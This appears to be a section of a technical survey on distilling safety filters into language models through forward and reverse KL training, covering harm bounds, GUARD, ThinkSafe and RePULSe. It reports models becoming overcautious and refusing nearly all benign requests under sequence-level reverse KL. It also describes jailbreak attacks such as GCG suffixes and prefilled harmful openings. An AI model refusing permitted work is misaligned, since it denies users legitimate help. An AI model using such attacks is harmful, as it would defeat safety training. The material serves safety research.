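Because fine-tuning on accepted answers minimises forward KL, it is possible to calculate how much harm it could leave behind. The divergence from the filtered distribution g is the training loss plus the average of log g(y), which does not depend on the student. As a sum over answers,

KL(g || s) = Σ g(y) · log(g(y)/s(y)).

A rejected answer has g(y) = 0 and contributes nothing to this sum, so the loss never evaluates the student's probability for it. Suppose two students match on the probability of every accepted answer, and both give rejected answers 1% in total. Their losses are identical even if one puts that 1% on mild insults and the other puts it on bomb-making instructions.

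Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that an autoregressive model (one that writes token by token) typically gives every possible answer some probability. That includes every answer the target produces, so the forward KL divergence stays finite.

### An upper limit on the harm

Let h be the share of the student's answers on some prompt that the filter would reject. If the filter never misses a harmful answer, the student's harmful mass is at most h. Now imagine running the filter on the student's answers, and let g′ be the distribution of those that pass. The student's own probability for an accepted answer is then (1−h) · g′(y). Substituting this into the divergence gives

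KL(g || s) = KL(g || g′) − log(1−h).

Kim and colleagues prove this identity as the main theorem behind GUARD, their method of training a student towards g and then filtering what it writes. In their notation the student is a′, and 1−h is its acceptance rate. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, a paper on restoring the safety of reasoning models, prove the same relation as a lemma. The first term measures how far the proportions among the student's accepted answers differ from the target's, and the second depends only on how often the student gives a rejected answer. Neither can be negative, so −log(1−h) is at most the whole divergence, and

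h ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(g || s)).

For small gaps, the right-hand side is almost equal to the gap itself. A gap of 0.01 nats permits about 1% harmful answers, 0.1 nats permits 9.5%, and 1 nat permits 63%. To guarantee less than one harmful answer in a million, a developer would need a gap of about 0.000001 nats. The limit applies to each prompt separately, whereas a training loss is an average over many prompts.

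A gap that small is very hard to achieve. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, averaged over the target's answers. For answers of 300 tokens, a total of 0.000001 nats allows about 3 × 10^−9 nats per token. Results from ordinary distillation give little reason to expect such precision. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters to match a teacher's next-token probabilities, and the divergence between student and teacher grew as the teacher became more capable. A student that starts as a copy of the base model has a large advantage over theirs, because it already matches most of the target and lacks only the filter's effect.

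### How little rare harm adds to the loss

Before training, the student is the base model. A perfect filter accepts a fraction 1−p of its answers, so the gap is −log(1−p). This gap is due entirely to harmful answers, and the base model is exactly at the upper limit. Training can lower the loss on that prompt by at most this gap, which is about 0.0001 nats at p = 0.0001.

The last column of the table shows how many answers an unfiltered sample must contain for the chance that none is harmful to fall to 1%. If the training data has fewer accepted answers than that, it could easily be free of harmful answers by luck rather than because of the filter.

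| Harmful mass p | Starting gap in nats | Answers needed before the absence of harm is unlikely to be luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 459 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | about 46,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | about 4.6 million |

Other statistics of the answers give no stronger signal. Lee and colleagues show that the average of any score between 0 and 1 differs between filtered and unfiltered answers by at most the share of answers the filter rejects. At p = 0.0001, filtering can therefore change the rate of correct answers, refusals or any other outcome by at most 0.01 percentage points.

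Random variation in training can easily hide a difference of 0.0001 nats. If training shifts the log-probabilities of individual answers up or down by about 0.1 nats, a developer must average over a million answers to reduce the standard error to 0.0001 nats.

Forward KL can even rank a completely safe but slightly overcautious student below a model that has learned nothing about the filter. Suppose 1% of the target's answers are harmless but resemble the harmful ones, such as safety advice about a dangerous chemical. A student that never gives a harmful answer, but gives these harmless ones only half as often as it should, has a gap of 0.0019 nats. The untrained base model has a gap of only 0.0001 nats.

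Because forward KL is a mode-covering objective, it often leaves non-negligible probability on bad outputs, as Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) warn in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They trained models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, whose proofs a computer can check, using a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. The settings nearer forward KL were best at finding at least one valid proof in 256 attempts. Those nearer reverse KL were best at getting a single attempt right, which is the kind of reliability a safety developer needs when returning one unfiltered answer.

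Training on the student's own answers helps only partly if the objective is still forward KL. Distributional policy gradient (DPG), an algorithm that GUARD uses, works this way. In the form that Kruszewski and colleagues give, each update changes an answer's log-probability in proportion to g(y)/s(y) − 1, where g is the filtered target distribution and s is the student's. For a rejected answer this weight is −1, whether the answer is mildly rude or extremely dangerous. If the student starts with a p = 0.0001 chance of writing a rejected answer, accepted answers initially have a weight of about 0.0001, and a rejected one appears about once in 10,000 draws. The student is therefore pushed directly away from a harmful answer only after producing it, which happens less often as training succeeds.

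### Doing better than the limit

A student may well cause less harm than the limit allows, because a neural network does not adjust the probability of each answer separately. On prompts where the base model usually causes harm, the accepted answers include many refusals. A student that learns to refuse from this strong signal may also refuse on prompts where harm was rare and the signal is weak.

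Lee and colleagues found that how much of the filter's protection the model keeps depends heavily on which prompts remain in the training data. In one comparison, they drew five answers per prompt from Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, and kept a prompt only if a safety classifier accepted all five. They then fine-tuned the model on one of the five answers to each remaining prompt. This did not improve the model's combined score, which averages the rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the rate of refusals on harmless prompts. The score rose from 19.6% to 21.3%, and lower is better.

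However, this procedure keeps a prompt with probability (1−p)^5, which is 59% at p = 0.1, 3% at p = 0.5 and one in 100,000 at p = 0.9. It therefore discards nearly all the prompts with a strong signal. The main method in *ThinkSafe* keeps many more of them by adding an instruction to refuse when the model generates training answers to harmful prompts. The student then trains on the accepted answers without that instruction. The combined measure fell to 4.5%, and the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, fell from 35% to 9%.

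Fine-tuning on accepted answers can therefore transfer a good deal of protection, but here much of it came from the instruction, which changed the target by making refusals more common in the training data than they would be in g. The classifier Llama Guard 3 both selected the training answers and judged harm on the benchmarks, so harmful answers that it misses could count as successes.

### GUARD's two experiments

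Kim and colleagues tested forward KL training on two constraints that the base model rarely met. In the first experiment, Google's Gemma-2B generated 30-token texts without a prompt, and the filter accepted a text only if it contained the string "amazing". The base model's acceptance rate was 0.0023, or one text in 435. In the second, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories continued five unhappy openings, and the filter accepted a story only if a classifier scored the last sentence above 0.98 for positive emotion. The acceptance rate before training was 0.005.

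The team compared fine-tuning on accepted texts with DPG. In the first experiment, a budget of 800,000 samples yielded only about 1,800 accepted texts for fine-tuning, and its progress levelled off. DPG kept improving because the student produced more acceptable texts as it learned. The best version used a warm start, in which the team prompted the base model to satisfy the constraint and fine-tuned it on the successful texts before switching to DPG.

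Forward KL training raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416 in the first experiment and from 0.005 to 0.306 in the second. Without GUARD's final rejection sampler, 58% of the texts still lacked the required word and 69% of the stories did not end happily enough.

The identity above splits the gap remaining after training in the first experiment into two parts. The base model started 6.07 nats from the target. After training, rejected texts accounted for 0.88 nats, and the reported divergence among accepted texts was 0.63 nats. If both figures describe the same trained model, the total gap was 1.51 nats. A gap of that size would allow up to 78% of the model's texts to be rejected, while the actual share was 58%.

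Training divided the odds of a violation by about 300 in the first experiment and by about 90 in the second. Factors like these would be valuable in a safety application, but the conditions differed in two important ways:

- **Violations were common.** The base model broke the constraint more than 99% of the time. The starting gap of 6.07 nats is about 60,000 times the gap for harm with p = 0.0001.
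- **The student had to produce something, not avoid it.** Every accepted text in the first experiment contained the word that the student was supposed to learn. If the filter forbids a word, the accepted texts merely lack it. Kim and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be inefficient in that case and to need a huge dataset, because it has no explicit negative examples.

The closest counterpart in safety is a jailbreak prompt where the base model nearly always complies and the answers the filter accepts are mostly refusals. The student then has a common failure to correct and a clear pattern to copy, provided the developer knows about the prompt and trains on it.

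Kim and colleagues also built a simple sampler that shows a large gap from the target doesn't have to mean many violations. It let the base model write 29 tokens and, if "amazing" had not yet appeared, forced the word as the last token. Every text met the constraint, yet the sampler was 6.06 nats from the target, almost as far as the untrained base model. The target consists mostly of texts with the word in an earlier position, and the sampler gave those texts the same low probability as the base model did.

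### Targets that no efficient model can match

More training might have narrowed the gaps in these experiments, but Kim and colleagues' worst-case theorem rules out closing the gap completely for some filters, unless P = NP. The full version of the theorem applies even to the set of answers a model can give. The puzzles in their construction are logical formulas, and a solution assigns true or false to each variable so that the formula is true.

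Suppose an efficient student could write all the accepted texts and no others. Anyone could then treat a formula as the beginning of a text and multiply the student's token probabilities to check whether it could write that beginning. A product of zero would mean that the formula has no solution. This would be a fast way to decide whether such formulas have solutions, which is an NP-complete problem, so P would equal NP. An ordinary softmax model can't match the accepted set for a simpler reason, which is that it gives every text a nonzero probability. The theorem shows that even an efficient model able to block tokens completely would fail unless P = NP.

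Sometimes an efficient autoregressive model cannot even roughly match a filtered distribution. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes texts built from two large random primes and their product. A program can write such a text quickly by choosing the primes first, but a model that has to write the product before the primes would need to factor it. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, every efficient autoregressive model is at least 0.99 from this distribution in statistical distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Filtering could produce the same distribution if a base model wrote random digits and the filter accepted only correct products of two primes.

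Such a filter accepts almost nothing, whereas a safety filter usually accepts nearly everything. Lee and colleagues note that the statistical distance between the filtered and unfiltered distributions equals the share of answers rejected. If the filter rejects one answer in 10,000, the base model is within 0.0001 of the target before any training, and the difficulty is in removing that remaining distance.

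For some filters, the theorem rules out an efficient student that never breaks the rule and keeps everything else exactly as it was. It does not show that a student must be unsafe. A student that refuses every request is efficient, and any sensible filter will accept all its answers. In the example with formulas, a student could keep writing one formula with its correct solution. Both students are very far from g, because they have lost nearly all of the base model's acceptable answers. A developer willing to lose some harmless answers has more options, but forward KL penalises that loss, as the example of the overcautious student showed.

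Computing the filtered distribution exactly can be hard even when the rule is simple. According to *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026), calculating the acceptance rate is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem) even for a rule about how a text of fixed length ends. First-order Markov models, in which each token depends only on the one before it, are an exception.

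Learning from accepted examples alone may also be computationally infeasible. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) study a learner that receives random strings accepted by an unknown rule and has to produce new ones with nearly the right distribution. Assuming that a certain kind of secure digital signature exists, they prove that no efficient learner can do this for some rules, even when it is easy to find a rule consistent with labelled examples and easy to sample once the rule is known. A developer distilling a safety filter is better placed, because the student starts from a capable base model and the developer can run the filter on any text. However, fine-tuning on a fixed set of accepted answers makes little use of the developer's access to the filter.

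### Zero probabilities and truncated decoding

A softmax never gives an answer zero probability, but this sets no useful lower limit on h, because an answer with a probability of 10^−40 would never matter in practice.

It also assumes that the system samples from the model's full distribution, as Kim and colleagues did in their first experiment to avoid distorting the model's output. Many systems use other methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling considers only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a threshold, such as 0.95. All three give the other tokens a probability of exactly zero. One could therefore reply that fine-tuning only needs to push harmful tokens below the cut-off, rather than eliminate them.

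A small change in the weights is sometimes enough to remove the harm completely on a given prompt. Suppose a model begins to comply with a harmful request with probability 0.06 and otherwise begins with a refusal. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps both options, because the refusal alone has a probability of only 0.94. If training lowers the probability of complying to 0.04, the refusal passes the threshold by itself and the model always refuses.

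But the cut-off applies to single tokens, whereas the filter evaluates whole answers. A harmful answer might depend on four successive choices, each with probability 0.1. Its total probability is 0.0001, yet nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps it, because the safer option at each step has a probability of 0.9, which is below the cut-off. Greedy decoding would remove this answer, but it increases harm when the harmful option is the likelier one. If a jailbreak raises the probability of complying at the first token to 0.9, the model complies every time under greedy decoding. Truncation tends to suppress rare behaviour and strengthen common behaviour, so it helps most on ordinary prompts, where harm was already rare.

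Distillation may also contribute nothing to any such benefit, since truncation acts on the base model in the same way. To measure what the training contributed, a developer has to compare the distilled and base models under the same decoding method. If the weights are openly released, users choose the decoding method and can return to full sampling.

Blocking tokens also distorts the distribution, even when the rule is as simple as a forbidden word. Kim and colleagues give the example of removing all texts that contain "malaria". In the filtered distribution, openings that lead naturally to the word, such as a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something, become less likely. A decoder that only blocks the word still writes those openings as often as before and then has to finish the sentence some other way. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) avoid this distortion in *Constrained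 Adaptive Rejection Sampling* by recording continuations that have broken the rule and subtracting their probability from later draws. The accepted texts then follow the filtered distribution exactly, with fewer wasted draws than in plain rejection sampling. The method avoids the most wasted draws when a violation can be detected early, because it can then rule out every text that begins the same way. If a safety filter checks only finished answers, the method can rule out only the answers already rejected, one at a time.

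## What reverse KL training keeps of the filter

As a sum over answers, reverse KL is

KL(s || g) = Σ s(y) · log(s(y)/g(y)).

Reverse KL penalizes the student for giving probability to rejected answers, which a safety developer would want and forward KL does not do, but the penalty is infinite however small that probability is. A rejected answer has g(y) = 0, so the sum contains a division by zero if the student gives the answer any probability. An ordinary softmax student gives every answer some probability, so its reverse KL is always infinite. A student that causes harm in half of its answers therefore has the same loss as one that causes harm once in 10^40 answers, and training does not favor the second.

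Developers therefore train towards a softened target, which gives rejected answers a very small probability instead of none. Two of the methods described earlier already do this. Best-of-N leaves a harmful share of p^N, which is tiny but positive, and using the classifier as the reward divides the odds of a rejected answer by exp(1/β) without ever reaching zero. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, set out why the second method amounts to minimising reverse KL. If g_β is the distribution proportional to a(y) · exp(r(y)/β), then

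average of r(y) − β · KL(s || a) = β · log Z_β − β · KL(s || g_β),

where Z_β is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the base model's answers. Z_β does not depend on the student, so training can raise the left-hand side only by moving the student closer to g_β in reverse KL. With β = 0.062, the softened target divides the odds of harm by about ten million. Its harmful mass is then one in a billion on a prompt where the base model's is 1%, and about one in a million where the base model's is 90%.

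### How much harm a small gap allows

From here on, g stands for the softened target and d for its harmful mass. Let q be the student's harmful mass, which with a perfect filter is the same as the share h in the previous section. Sorting the answers into harmful and safe ones splits the divergence into four parts:

KL(s || g) = q · log(q/d) + (1−q) · log((1−q)/(1−d)) + q · KL(harmful) + (1−q) · KL(safe).

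The last two terms measure how far the student's proportions among the harmful answers, and among the safe ones, differ from the target's. Neither can be negative, and dropping them gives

q · log(q/d) + (1−q) · log((1−q)/(1−d)) ≤ KL(s || g).

When d is one in a billion, a reverse KL gap of 0.01 nats limits q to at most about 0.08%. The limit rises to 0.7% for a gap of 0.1 nats and 6% for a gap of 1 nat. Under forward KL, a gap of 0.01 nats allows q to reach about 1%.

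Reverse KL is thus roughly ten times stricter at these gaps, but the 0.08% it allows is still 800 times one in a million. For small q, the left-hand side is close to q · (log(q/d) − 1), so harm adds about log(q/d) − 1 nats per unit of probability, compared with 1 nat under forward KL. Because this amount grows only logarithmically as d shrinks, making the target much stricter helps only a little. With d = 10^−100, a gap of 0.01 nats still allows one harmful answer in about 22,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million at that gap would require a d of around 10^−4,350. Alternatively, a developer could keep d at one in a billion and shrink the gap to 0.000006 nats, which is only six times the gap forward KL would require.

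The value of d can change which model ranks closer to the target in reverse KL. The overcautious student from the previous section, which gives harmless chemical safety advice too rarely, is 0.0015 nats from the target. When d = 10^−9, the untrained base model, with p = 0.0001, is 0.0011 nats away, so it still ranks ahead of the safer student. When d = 10^−20, the base model is 0.0036 nats away and the student ranks ahead.

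### Harm that the student almost never writes

The limit above assumes that the developer knows the gap. In practice, training estimates it from answers the student has just written. If q is one in a million, a batch of 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of containing no harmful ones, and the estimate then leaves out the harmful term. Even when the true loss is infinite, as in the case at the start of this section, the estimate from such a batch would be finite. To use the limit to show that q is below one in a million, a developer would first need enough samples to find harm at that rate, and could then estimate q directly by counting the harmful answers.

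The same shortage affects the training updates. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) gives the usual update for reverse KL over whole answers, which draws an answer from the student and changes its log-probability in proportion to log(s(y)/g(y)). Averaged over all possible draws, this update points in the right direction. But when q is one in a million, a run that draws 100,000 answers has a 90% chance of never drawing a harmful one, and a run that draws a million still has a 37% chance. Zhao and colleagues point out that the student receives fewer direct corrections as it improves.

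Unlimited sampling would not entirely solve this. Consider a model in which a single adjustable score sets the probability of harm. The exact reverse KL gradient for that score is roughly q · log(q/d), which shrinks with q. At a fixed learning rate, each tenfold reduction in harm takes more than ten times as many steps as the one before. The forward KL gradient, about q − d, shrinks in much the same way.

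A teacher that provides a probability for every possible next token reduces the sampling problem, because training can then lower the probability of a harmful token the student has never sampled. This helps less when the harm begins only after several unlikely tokens, because the student must sample those tokens before training can compare its probabilities with the teacher's for the tokens that follow. A safety filter doesn't provide these probabilities, so the developer would probably have to train a second model to estimate them.

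### RePULSe: training a model to find the bad answers

Zhao and colleagues deal with the shortage of bad answers by training a second language model, the proposal, to write them. Their method, RePULSe, trains the proposal to imitate the distribution

u(y) proportional to s(y) · exp(−k · r(y)),

where r is the reward and k sets how strongly u favours low rewards. An answer is likely under u if it scores badly and the student still has some tendency to give it. Since u changes with the student, the proposal keeps turning to whichever bad answers remain most likely.

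At each training step, the proposal generates several answers to a prompt. To correct for the difference between the proposal and u, the program weights each answer by s(y) · exp(−k · r(y)) divided by the proposal's probability for it, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The proposal then learns from the weighted answers by minimising forward KL. Zhao and colleagues chose this mode-covering direction so that the proposal would find as many kinds of bad answer as possible. The student generates its own answers and learns from their rewards by REINFORCE. The same update lowers the student's log-probability for the proposal's weighted answers, with a strength α that the developer sets.

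The weights add up to 1 on every prompt, so the push against bad answers keeps its total strength however rare they become. In ordinary training, this push fades and progress slows. The push also continues on harmless prompts, where the proposal tended to write nonsense, so part of the extra training went into suppressing nonsense. Average performance suffered if α was too high, and values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best.

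The first test was small enough to calculate the probability of a bad answer exactly. DistilGPT2, a small open model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An answer was bad if it contained a token from a short hand-picked list, mostly swear words. There were only about 50,000 possible first tokens, so the researchers could run the model on each one and add up the probabilities of bad answers. REINFORCE and PPO reduced this total quickly at first and then made little further progress, as expected from the argument about sampling. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended at a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

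The next tests used more realistic models and prompts:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Reward below which an answer counted as bad | −5 | −7 |
| Held-out prompts and answers to each | 10,000 × 5 | 2,500 × 4 |
| Training runs averaged | 10 | 5 |

Both settings used 20,000 training prompts, some harmful and some ordinary, and a penalty for moving away from the base model. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, so the team gave every method the same number of samples, which meant half as many updates to the student for RePULSe. They compared the share of bad answers with the average return, which is the reward minus the penalty. In both settings, RePULSe had a better trade-off between the two than the alternatives, particularly where bad answers were rarest.

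By the identity at the start of this section, a higher return means a smaller reverse KL divergence from the softened target. Students equally close to the target can therefore differ in how often they produce bad answers, and RePULSe favours those that produce fewer. Applied strongly enough, it makes bad answers rarer than in the target, but lowers the return.

These results concern only moderately rare failures, because a test with 50,000 answers per run cannot distinguish a rate of one harmful answer in a million from zero. The target in setting 2 was also quite soft. With a penalty strength of 2, it made an answer scoring −7 only about 400 times less likely, relative to one scoring 5, than the base model did. The reward model used to train the student also determined which answers counted as bad, so any harm it failed to detect would have gone unpenalised in training and uncounted in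 the test.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked the students. They chose ten held-out harmful requests, such as one for help with tax fraud, and ran greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search method, for 250 steps to find a ten-token suffix intended to make the student begin with a compliant phrase. The student then answered each request with its suffix 1,000 times, and the attack succeeded if at least one answer scored below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the attack success rate, which is the share of the ten requests on which the attack succeeded, but one success more or less changes the rate in a single run by 10 percentage points. The criterion is strict, but a student can pass it on a request and still produce harmful answers at a rate that matters. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, all 1,000 will be safe 37% of the time.

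RePULSe did better than the other methods in runs that had nearly converged. With weaker penalties for leaving the base model, training took longer to converge, and the other methods, which made twice as many updates, did much better. The models were small, and Zhao and colleagues expect the proposal to be harder to train when the base model already behaves well, because it would encounter few bad answers to learn from. They also note that the proposal is trained to be harmful, so a capable version could do damage if someone stole or released it.

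A filter that only accepts or rejects poses another difficulty. In limited tests, the team replaced the graded score in u with a simple threshold and got worse results. They suspect that the proposal learns nothing from the threshold when none of its answers falls below it, whereas a graded score always shows which answers are worse. A developer would probably want to use the classifier's underlying score instead of its accept-or-reject decision.

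### Lost variety and refusals

Reverse KL penalises a student only lightly for answers it no longer gives. In the chemical example, the safety advice makes up 1% of the target's answers. A student that drops it completely is 0.01 nats from the target in reverse KL and infinitely far away in forward KL. If 90% of the target's replies to an awkward request are refusals, a student that always refuses can be as little as 0.11 nats away in reverse KL.

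In an extreme case from RePULSe's toy experiment, a student trained without a penalty for diverging from the base model typically completed "This man is a" with "member member" or "contributor contributor". The toxicity classifier gave these completions good scores, but they made no sense in English. With a strong penalty, the completions included "good man" and "college professor".

The clearest evidence on refusals comes from Strauss and colleagues, who studied on-policy distillation from a larger model. They compared a sequence-level objective, the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole answers, with token-level objectives, which compare the two models' next-token probabilities at each position of an answer the student has written. The token-level objectives do not account for how the choice of one token affects the comparison at later positions.

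The safety experiment used 6,000 requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, half harmful and half benign. The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-8B. A language model judged which answers were refusals. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests, but the student trained with sequence-level reverse KL refused nearly all requests, both benign and harmful. Students trained with token-level objectives, including token-level reverse KL, refused fewer benign requests and more harmful ones than before training. The sequence-level objective also caused excessive refusals of benign requests when the experiment was repeated with Gemma models.

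Token-level reverse KL did not have this effect, so mode-seeking alone cannot explain it. Strauss and colleagues attribute it to what they call a future agreement bias. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the student's and teacher's predictions soon match once a refusal begins, whereas they can differ much more over a long helpful answer. If the student differs from the teacher by 0.1 nats per token, a helpful answer of 300 tokens adds 30 nats to the loss. Always giving a refusal that the teacher gives only once in a million times adds 13.8 nats. Until the student learns to write long answers much more like the teacher's, it can lower its loss by refusing.

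The same bias can make learning extremely slow. Strauss and colleagues prove this for a task in which a student must follow a path through a branching tree. After a wrong first turn, the teacher picks every later turn at random, as the untrained student does. Because the two agree perfectly there, the sequence-level objective first teaches the student to take that wrong turn. The number of updates needed to correct the mistake grows exponentially with the square of the tree's depth, while the number needed for token-level training grows only slightly faster than linearly with depth.

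This matters for filters because they judge whole answers, so reverse KL training with a filter is normally sequence-level. The conditions are milder, however, because the student starts as a copy of the base model and its continuations differ from the target's only where the filter rejects something.

A formula from the paper indicates the size of the effect. At each token, the sequence-level objective acts like a token-level objective with a shifted target. The shift multiplies a token's probability by exp(−D), before rescaling, where D is the reverse KL between the student's and the target's continuations after that token. With β = 0.062, if the filter would reject 10% of the base model's continuations of a helpful opening, D is 1.5 nats at the start of training, and the opening gets only 22% of its weight under the original target, relative to a refusal. If the filter would reject 1%,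 the opening gets 86%, and if it would reject none, there is no distortion. Excessive refusals should therefore occur mainly on borderline requests. A stricter target makes them more likely, and they should become less frequent as the student learns to continue the helpful opening safely.

### The direction of KL and the source of the answers

Reverse KL is usually trained on answers written by the student and forward KL on answers written by the target, but with token-level objectives, developers can choose the KL direction and the source of the answers separately. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that if the student is close to the target in every context, forward and reverse KL have the same gradient to first order. This holds whichever model writes the text, as long as the source stays fixed during training. A student that starts as a copy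 of the base model is already very close to the filtered distribution on ordinary prompts, but the result requires closeness in every context, so closeness on ordinary prompts alone doesn't show that a developer can choose either direction.

That conclusion fails for very unlikely tokens, because being close here means that the ratio of the two probabilities is near 1. A small difference between them is not enough. Let q and d now be the student's and the target's probabilities for one harmful token. From the formulas in Strauss and colleagues, the force pushing the token down is

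- q − d under forward KL, and
- q · (log(q/d) − KL(s || g)) under reverse KL, with the divergence taken over the next token.

If q is 1% larger than d, both expressions are close to 0.01 · d. If q is one in a million and d is one in a billion, the probabilities differ by less than 0.000001 but their ratio is 1,000. Reverse KL then pushes about seven times as hard as forward KL, though both forces are tiny because they are proportional to q.

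Forward KL is faster than reverse KL at making an unlikely token more likely. Suppose that on a jailbreak prompt the student begins a refusal with probability 0.001 and the target does so with probability 0.9. The gradient raising this token's logit is about 0.9 under forward KL but only about 0.009 under reverse KL. Strauss and colleagues prove that with forward KL, the number of updates needed to raise such a token grows with the logarithm of one over its starting probability. With reverse KL, it grows roughly as a power of one over the starting probability, so very unlikely tokens need far more updates.

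They confirmed the difference on a programming task in which a student had to learn the names of 96 Python functions first released after it was. With forward KL, the student soon named the right function as often as the teacher did, but with reverse KL it learned much more slowly. On school mathematics, where the student already had some skill, reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better, and its advantage grew with the size of the teacher. Learning to refuse a jailbreak that the base model nearly always obeys is more like the programming task.

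Zucchet and Linderman measured how the KL direction and the source of the answers affect variety, using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. They distilled three larger Qwen3 models into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems, testing every combination of direction and source. Forward KL always raised the student's entropy, and reverse KL always lowered it. Letting the student write the answers raised entropy slightly, but the direction had two to three times as large an effect. The low variety that people associate with on-policy distillation therefore came mainly from reverse KL. Each combination had only one training run, but the pattern held for all three teachers.

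This ranking may not apply to harm that occurs once in a million answers. Such an answer adds only about 0.00001 nats to the distribution's entropy, so entropy barely reflects it. A comparison in RePULSe is more relevant. Zhao and colleagues kept the loss the same but took the bad answers from the student's own samples instead of the proposal's, and this version did worse where bad answers were rarest. When harm is that rare, whether training encounters any of it depends on where the answers come from.

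### Mixing the two directions

The Jeffreys divergence, which BOND uses, is a weighted sum of forward and reverse KL. If the weights are equal, the total is 0.01 nats and d is one in a billion, the student's harmful mass can be at most 0.14%. This limit is nearly as strict as the one from pure reverse KL, and the forward term strongly penalises a student for dropping a whole class of harmless answers. A mixture also helps with jailbreaks. Strauss and colleagues found that an equal mixture raised unlikely tokens about as fast as forward KL alone, both in theory and on the programming task. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two, was slow like reverse KL.

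Mixing forward and reverse KL makes it no easier to find rare harm. About one in a billion of the target's answers is harmful, and perhaps one in a million of the student's, so training is unlikely to sample a harmful answer from either. The reverse half, when applied to whole answers, may also bias the student towards refusals. The forward half counteracts this by training the student on helpful answers that the filter accepts, but the experiment on WildJailbreak did not include this mixture.

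BOND's moving anchor also risks reducing variety, because the target depends on the student and each loss of variety passes into the next target. Zucchet and Linderman saw this happen in self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra information about the task. Entropy collapsed under reverse KL, and also when the teacher was always the student's latest version. A teacher that was a running average of the student avoided the second kind of collapse. J-BOND's anchor is also a running average, so it probably has some of the same protection.

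The table shows what each combination means for a developer whose only teacher is a safety filter. BOND combines the top-left and bottom-right cells, and RePULSe adds the proposal's answers to the bottom-right cell.

| | Target writes the answers | Student writes the answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward KL** | Fine-tuning on accepted answers. Preserves variety, but the student never trains on a rejected answer. | DPG, as in GUARD. Pushes a rejected answer down directly, but only after the student has written it. |
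| **Reverse KL** | Requires the target's next-token probabilities, which a filter does not supply. | Reinforcement learning with the classifier as reward, or vBoN. Penalises harm more heavily, but rarely draws rare harm and may cause excessive refusals. |

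## Jailbreak prompts and partly written harmful answers

The limits worked out so far apply to one prompt at a time and assume that the student writes its whole answer. But an attacker chooses the prompt and can sometimes also choose how the answer begins. A run-time filter is less vulnerable to both tactics because it checks the finished answer to every prompt, including unfamiliar ones. The student has learned only from its training prompts and has to choose each token before the rest of the answer exists.

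### Prompts that training hardly covered

A training loss averages over prompts, so a good average can hide a small group of prompts on which the student does badly. Suppose the forward KL gap averages 0.0001 nats over all prompts, and the group makes up one prompt in ten thousand. If the student matches the target everywhere else, the gap on the group can be 1 nat, which allows the student to give harmful answers to those prompts up to 63% of the time. The student reaches this limit if the base model gives harmful answers to the group 63% of the time and training has changed nothing there. In ordinary traffic, about one in 16,000 of this student's answers would be a harmful answer to a prompt from the group. Someone who sends only prompts from the group would get a harmful answer 63% of the time.

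Reverse KL is stricter, but it too sets only a weak limit on prompts that are rare enough in training. If the softened target gives harmful answers a probability of one in a billion, a gap of 1 nat on those prompts allows the model to answer harmfully about 6% of the time. If the prompts are ten times rarer, the same average allows a gap of 10 nats on them, and the limit rises to 52%. The average sets no limit on prompts that never occur in training, and these include many jailbreaks because people write them after the model's release.

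A student model that learns to refuse one kind of request may also refuse disguised versions of it, so its errors won't necessarily be concentrated in one type of prompt. But attackers look for the disguised prompts that it fails to refuse.

A filter is also a trained model, and its average miss rate can hide bad cases too. But a filter that judges only the answer has an easier task than the student in one respect. It can ignore how the request was worded, because instructions for making a poison read much the same whether the request was blunt or disguised. The student has to recognize a disguised request before it writes the first token.

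### What the target prescribes for the next token

The next-token rule given earlier multiplies the base model's probability a(t | x) by V(x followed by t) / V(x), where V(x) is the chance that the filter will accept the base model's continuation of the partial answer x. Suppose the base model begins to comply with a harmful request half the time and otherwise begins to refuse. If the filter accepts every continuation of the refusal but only 2% of the continuations of the compliant opening, V is 0.51 at the start, and the rule lowers the probability of the compliant opening from 0.5 to about 0.02. Once the refusal has begun, V stays at 1, so the filtered distribution is identical to the base model's.

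On the compliant branch, the target differs sharply from the base model. If the accepted 2% are answers that switch to a warning at the next token, the target always switches there. But only 2% of the target's answers to this prompt take the compliant branch, so a student trained on the target's answers gets few examples of switching from compliance to a warning.

If the partly written answer already contains a usable harmful instruction, the filter will reject it however it ends. V(x) is then zero, the rule divides zero by zero, and the target is undefined. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) discusses similar dead ends in text that must obey a formal rule. For example, if no word may have more than five letters, a writer who has written "mortg" has almost no way to continue. The filtered distribution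 avoids such openings but provides no way to continue from one that has no acceptable ending.

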